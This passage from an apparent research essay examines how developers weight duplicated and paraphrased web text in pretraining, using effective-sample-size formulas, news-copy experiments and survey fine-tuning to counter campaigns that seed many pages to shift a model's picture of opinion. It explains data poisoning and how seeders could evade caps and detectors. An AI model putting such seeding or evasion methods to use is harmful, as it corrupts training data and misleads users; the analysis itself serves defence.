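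Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing groups with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that thinning groups of fewer than about 100 can do harm. Keeping one copy of each repeated line across all snapshots also did worse in their tests than leaving the lines alone. Their overall score combines tests of knowledge and common sense, so it doesn't isolate recall. But their result agrees with Tencent's in favoring heavy thinning of large groups and caution with small ones.

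If the number of copies partly indicates quality, a developer could measure quality more directly and use that to decide how often to repeat each document. Fang and colleagues ranked each document by a quality classifier and by its number of copies, and used the worse of the two ranks. They used the same model size and training budget as in their comparison of selection methods, and selected from 3.8 trillion tokens. A model trained on one copy of each of the best documents scored 46.0 on MMLU, compared with 42.2 for one trained on a random sample. When the best documents were repeated up to four times and weaker ones fewer times, the model scored 44.2.

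Repetition helped when text was scarce. With only 280 billion tokens to choose from, many of them duplicates, documents were selected by the classifier's score alone. A model trained on up to five copies of the best documents scored 30.4 on MMLU, compared with 28.3 when the training tokens were spread over as many good documents as possible. So repeating a good page can be better than adding a poor one, though adding a new good page is better still.

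Their results also show why random sampling's large lead over keeping one copy on MMLU may exaggerate the harm from deduplication. The deduplicated model had scored little better than guessing. Fang and colleagues repeated the comparison with Zyphra's deduplicated version of the dataset. Deduplication lowered the score by 12.8 points for a model with seven billion parameters, but by only 1.5 points for one with about 12 billion, which also trained on more text. Models of this kind may begin to do better than guessing at seven billion parameters, so a small difference in the data could have a large effect at that size.

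### From matching passages to narrative clusters

None of these experiments grouped text by what it claims, but they suggest that keeping one document per narrative cluster would be a mistake, since keeping only one copy hurt recall even when the surplus copies were identical. Documents in a narrative cluster differ in wording and detail, and that variety seems to make a fact easy to retrieve. Capping clusters at thousands of documents looks much safer for well-known facts.

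The reasons for thinning very large groups hardest are less likely to apply to independently written accounts of the same story. A sentence with ten thousand exact copies is usually boilerplate, but a story with ten thousand independent accounts may be about a war or an election. A rule that keeps only one document from a very large group would remove the most text about events that many people thought worth describing.

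The gain in general ability is uncertain too. Kazdan and colleagues derive how much independent training signal n documents with the same meaning provide, counted in unrelated documents:

n/(1 + ρ(n − 1))

Again, ρ is the common part's fraction of each document's effect on the model. With ρ = 0.01, ten thousand documents are worth about 99 unrelated ones, and the thousand kept under a cap are worth about 91. By this estimate, the cap discards almost nothing of general use and makes room for 9,000 other documents. But the training runs by Kazdan and colleagues used exact copies, which they describe as a worst case, so the benefit of removing paraphrases is probably smaller.

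The formula also leaves out details that differ between documents. A letter about free libraries may mention when a branch opened or who paid for the building, which few other pages may record. Suppose ten of the 10,000 letters mention one such fact. If the developer keeps 1,000 letters at random, the chance of keeping at least one of those ten is 65%. If the developer keeps 100, the chance is about 10%. A cap on common stories can therefore remove rare facts, and a test that covers only the main story wouldn't detect the loss.

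Recall is most at risk where a false answer is also common. Liu and colleagues asked about facts such as capital cities, for which few pages give a different answer. But many pages claim that humans use only a tenth of their brains. If the cap were smaller than both the cluster of pages repeating this myth and the cluster correcting it, the two would get equal weight. The results of Churina and colleagues suggest that models would then repeat the myth more often.

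## Limiting influence while keeping a record of the count

A cap of 1,000 limits how much text about the river the model trains on, but it also determines how evenly divided the debate looks. A developer could separate these two effects by limiting the text and giving the model the size of each cluster in some other way. Nobody appears to have built a complete system that does this, but researchers have tested several of its parts.

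### Counting sources instead of documents

Ten thousand pages from one office are close to a single source, while ten thousand letters from strangers are close to ten thousand sources. For the cases in between, survey statisticians have a formula of the same form as the one that Kazdan and colleagues derived for training signal. People in the same household or village tend to give similar answers, so a group of n of them provides less information than n unrelated people. The *effective sample size* is the number of unrelated people who would provide as much:

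n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r measures how alike the group's members are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). At r = 0 the group counts in full, and at r = 1 it counts as one person. In between, the effective size levels off at 1/r as the group grows, so at r = 0.05 no group can count for more than 20 people.

Biologists use the same formula. *Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions* gives the example of 20 heart cells from each of ten rats. With r = 0.5, the 200 cells are worth about 19 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models that judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were worth 2.18 independent ones, and adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9%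 of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges with the same individual accuracy.

In the river example, suppose r is 0.0001 for the people who wrote independently and 0.05 for the mining company's pages, and the developer counts each group separately.

| Group | Documents | r | Effective count |
|---|---|---|---|
| View A (the mine polluted the river) | 9,000 | 0.0001 | 4,737 |
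| View B, original documents | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 909 |
| View B, seeded documents | 10,000 | 0.05 | 20 |

With weighting, B's share is about 16% both before and after the campaign. Without weighting, it rises from 10% to 55%. A million more seeded pages would not change the weighted share, because the campaign has already reached its ceiling of 20. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found such ceilings to be "remarkably low" for sources whose errors are related.

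The method still distorts the true balance a little, from 10% to 16%, because even an r of 0.0001 nearly halves A's count. *Intracluster correlation coefficients for neonatal trials* warns that in medicine, too, even a small correlation matters a good deal if the groups are large.

The result depends almost entirely on estimating r correctly. If the developer sets the company's r at 0.001, the campaign counts as 909 documents and B's share rises to 28%. At 0.0001, B reaches 56%, slightly more than with no weighting. Setting r too high is worse. If the 9,000 people who blame the mine had all adapted one template letter and the developer set their r at 0.05, they would count as 20 documents, and B would have 98% of the total before the company published anything. Genuine movements often share wording because many people take part by using a shared template.

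Counting each group separately also matters because the formula assumes that all the documents in a group are about equally alike. Otherwise, the company could reduce its critics' influence by publishing near-identical pages that also blame the mine. If it published 10,000 such pages and the software pooled them with A's documents, the average r would rise to about 0.014, and A's effective count would fall from 4,737 to 72.

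The formula is only an analogy here. In a survey, statisticians estimate r from how much answers vary within and between groups. All the documents in a narrative cluster make the same claim, so there is no such variation to measure. A developer would have to infer r from signs of a common origin, such as shared owners, copied quotations or publication times. Similar meaning is poor evidence of a common origin, because ten thousand strangers who want free libraries will also write similar things.

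### A test on copied news

The closest test of counting by source comes from news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles for copies and linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. They then had language models judge which claims in a stream of reports a smaller model should learn. A judge saw either every report of a claim or only the earliest report from each group of linked copies.

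Comparing wording did not link any of the articles that a language model had rewritten, so the researchers added a test based on names, dates, numbers and quotations. If fewer than 40% of these details in a later article were new, the software treated the article as a copy. The table shows how often phi4, a model with 14 billion parameters, accepted claims that the researchers had inserted into real articles.

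| Type of claim | All reports shown | One report per group |
|---|---|---|
| True | 51% | 49% |
| False, reprinted by other outlets | 57% | 9% |
| False, reworded by a language model | 67% | 14% |
| False, reworded with invented details | 67% | 34% |
| False, from two sources that coordinate without copying | 62% | 61% |

The 9% figure makes the method look better than it is, because the same software had found those reprints. The figures for reworded articles don't have this problem, and they are the best evidence so far that counting by source can work against paraphrase. But the method had no effect in the last row, where a seeder hires two writers and has each start from scratch.

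The loss also depended on which model judged the claims. Llama 3.2, a smaller model, accepted 34% of true claims when it was given every report and only 24% when it was given one per group. Repetition had made it more likely to accept true claims as well as false ones.

Source counts alone made a poor rule. When Metales and colleagues dropped the judge and accepted any claim with two apparently separate sources, they rejected half of the true claims because those had only one source. In a simulated version of the test, the rule also accepted 57% of the copied lies. The software caught 92% of lightly edited reprints, but with ten copies of each lie, the chance of missing at least one was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, and one missed copy counts as a second source. The newer test also caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on the same source as an earlier article, since journalists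 usually add new names and figures.

This experiment controlled which claims a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned in fine-tuning, and did not change pretraining weights. Once a claim was admitted to training, using every copy instead of one barely changed how often the model absorbed it (86% against 83% for lies about invented people). The experiment therefore supports removing copies before the evidence is judged, but provides little support for any particular training weight.

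Counting the websites that carry a claim would be easier than tracing copies, but also easier to manipulate. Graf and colleagues showed that text posted in public comment sections can end up in training data, so a claim planted by one person can appear on many sites with unrelated owners.

### Putting the count in the training text

A developer who caps a cluster can still record its original size, as the *K2-V2* team does for near-duplicates. Vinagre and colleagues' software can also keep every duplicate and label it with its group's identity and size. Keeping such records requires almost no extra resources and lets the developer change the capping rule or correct the model's probabilities later. The model learns nothing from these records because they are stored separately from the text.

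A model can learn from a record of the count only if that record is in the text it reads. *The SMeL Test* (2025) notes that developers normally pretrain on text without naming its source, which leaves a model to guess the source from style. Adding the source seems to help. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each page's web address before its text and found consistent gains in models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters. The main benefit came from showing which documents share a source, which a model would need to know to distinguish ten thousand pages on one site from ten thousand pages on separate sites.

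In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained on 60 billion tokens with URLs matched one trained on 100 billion tokens without them, but quality scores and topic labels didn't noticeably speed up training. A label giving the size of a cluster might be just as unhelpful.

Some evidence suggests that models can learn to give more weight to text with one label than to text with another. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on invented aliases for famous people. One random string marked the correct aliases and another marked the false ones, and the model could infer which was which from separate questions and answers. When they then trained the model on new aliases without any questions, it learned more from those with the reliable mark.

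The difference was small, though it grew with model size. In one test, the model also learned more from aliases with a completely new mark than from those with the reliable one, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain. Reliability also differs from popularity, and none of these experiments tested whether a model could use labels to estimate how common a view is.

A more direct method is to cap the river documents and add a few sentences that state the count, such as "By June 2026, 4,100 separate publishers had stated that the mine polluted the river, and 600 had denied it." These would add very little to the training data, but the developer would have to word them in several ways and spread them through training for the model to recall them reliably. They should also make clear that they count publishers, not residents.

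An experiment by Metales and colleagues, who put notes about sources in judges' prompts, suggests that errors in the record could do real damage. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of false claims about invented people after one report and 76% after three identical ones. When a note said that all three were reprints of one wire story, it accepted none, and it also rejected true claims with the same note. The note should have made the three reports count as one, but the model responded as if it were a warning. The note had little effect on Phi4 and Llama 3.2.

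*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models strongly discount exact repeats within a prompt, but concluded that combining evidence reliably still requires information about where it came from and which sources depend on each other.

### Polls in training and at answer time

Surveys measure directly how common a view is, so the developer doesn't need to keep the count for much-studied questions. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* tested training on survey results, using 3,229 questions from Pew surveys. The training loss compared the model's probability for each answer letter with the share of a named group, such as people in the southern United States, that chose that answer. It penalised the model most for giving too little probability to common answers.

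The researchers then tested the models on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. For the largest model, Llama-3-70B, the distance from the real answers, measured along the answer scale, fell from 0.160 with the best prompt to 0.096 after fine-tuning. Giving every answer an equal share would have scored 0.208, and a fresh sample of real respondents about 0.033. Training on polls therefore closed about half of the gap between the best prompt and a fresh sample, and it worked on questions and groups that weren't in the training data.

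Fine-tuning may need only a modest amount of data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) trained four small models on individual answers to three surveys. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, the typical diversity of the models' answers was within 10% of the target in every combination of model and survey. This result concerns only the spread of answers, and a model can have the right spread but still favour the wrong answer. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) warns that fine-tuning on surveys can erase differences between cultures.

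Survey training works well with a cap because a seeder can't change a poll by publishing more pages, but training the answer probabilities changes the behaviour distribution. A developer who wants to improve only the knowledge distribution has to train the model to report, when asked, what share of people give each answer. Liu and colleagues recommend that studies of simulated opinion measure both distributions.

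Opinions also change after training ends. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) asked models to estimate survey answers for particular countries and years, and found them less reliable on change over time than on differences between countries. Looking up a current poll avoids this problem without changing the training weights, and lets the user check the figure, the date and the wording of the question.

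Lookup has had mixed results so far. In the election study by Parikh and colleagues, web search did not reliably help, and some models declined to give percentages at all. The study used models from 2024 and simply gave them search results. A better design would send questions about public opinion to a list of trusted survey archives. That would make it harder for the mining company to pass off its own leading survey as evidence, although somebody would have to decide which pollsters belong on the list.

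Neither method helps much with unpolled local disputes like the one about the river, where the developer still needs source counts.

### Capping only suspicious clusters

A developer could also leave most large clusters alone and cap only those with other signs of a campaign. Possible signs include common ownership behind sites that look unrelated, accounts created on the same day, and the same unusual mistake on many pages. If the signs were reliable, this would reduce the weight of the company's pages but not the library letters, and would preserve almost all the information about common views.

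Copying alone is a weak sign. Metales and colleagues labelled 150 pairs of linked news articles and judged 123 of them to be real copies. The other 27 were linked in error because they shared boilerplate such as login pages. Of the 123 real copies, 92 were agency stories or articles shared between papers with the same owner, which is ordinary practice in the news business. Timing can mislead too, since a real spill would make thousands of people write about the river on the same day.

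Even an accurate detector would make many mistakes if campaigns were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 large clusters are campaigns, and the detector catches 90% of campaigns and wrongly flags 5% of honest clusters. It then flags 90 campaigns and 495 honest clusters, so about 85% of the clusters it caps are honest. A general cap would still be far worse, because it would cap all 9,900 honest clusters.

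Whether to act on a flag depends on the cost of each mistake. Let C be the harm from capping an honest cluster, S the harm from leaving a campaign at full weight, and q the probability that a flagged cluster is a campaign. Capping does less expected harm when

q > C/(C + S)

If missing a campaign is twice as harmful as capping an honest cluster, capping is justified only when q is above one third. In the example q is 15%, so the developer should leave the flagged clusters alone or have people check them first. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of honest clusters instead of 5%, q would rise to 48% and capping would be justified.

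The harm from capping varies by cluster. Capping the library letters does little harm if the model has learned the poll results, but more if the letters are the only evidence of what people think. The detector's mistakes would also affect some groups more than others. Trade unions, churches and patients' groups often give their members a text to copy, so the detector would flag their views more often than those of people who write alone. A well-funded seeder can pay to avoid the signs the detector looks for, while volunteers with a template probably won't know about them.

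No published experiment seems to have tested a selective cap on narrative clusters. The news experiment's results for coordinated sources suggest that signs from the text alone won't be enough, and developers working from a web archive often have little other information.

### Who chooses the rule, and who can see it

The people who prepare a developer's training data now choose its weighting rule, usually by looking at benchmark scores. A cap on narratives is a different kind of decision, because any cap strict enough to matter will shrink some views that most people actually hold. Developers may also have a stake in some clusters, such as criticism of AI companies. Setting the rule before anyone looks at which views it affects would remove one temptation to favor the developer's interests.

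Unless a developer discloses its data choices, outsiders can't tell how far those choices shaped a model's estimates of public opinion. Gong and colleagues faced a version of this problem because they couldn't rule out that GPT-4o mini had been trained on their survey's results. Open projects show that publishing these choices is practical. Penedo and colleagues released their weighting rule, code and a version of the dataset from before filtering, so anyone can apply a different rule and compare the results.

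Hiding the cap gives the developer only a little protection against seeders. A seeder who knows that the cap is 1,000 can split a campaign into stories of 999 pages each, but one who doesn't know it can still vary the stories. The developer has more reason to hide the signs that mark a cluster as suspicious, because a seeder who knows them can avoid them.

As a reasonable compromise, the developer could publish the form of the rule and its effect on a fixed list of questions, but show the detection signals only to outside auditors. For each question, the developer could report the balance of views in the text before and after weighting, next to a good poll where one exists. A reader could then see, for example, that the rule had cut support for free libraries from 90% of the documents to 75%, compared with 70% of the public in a poll.
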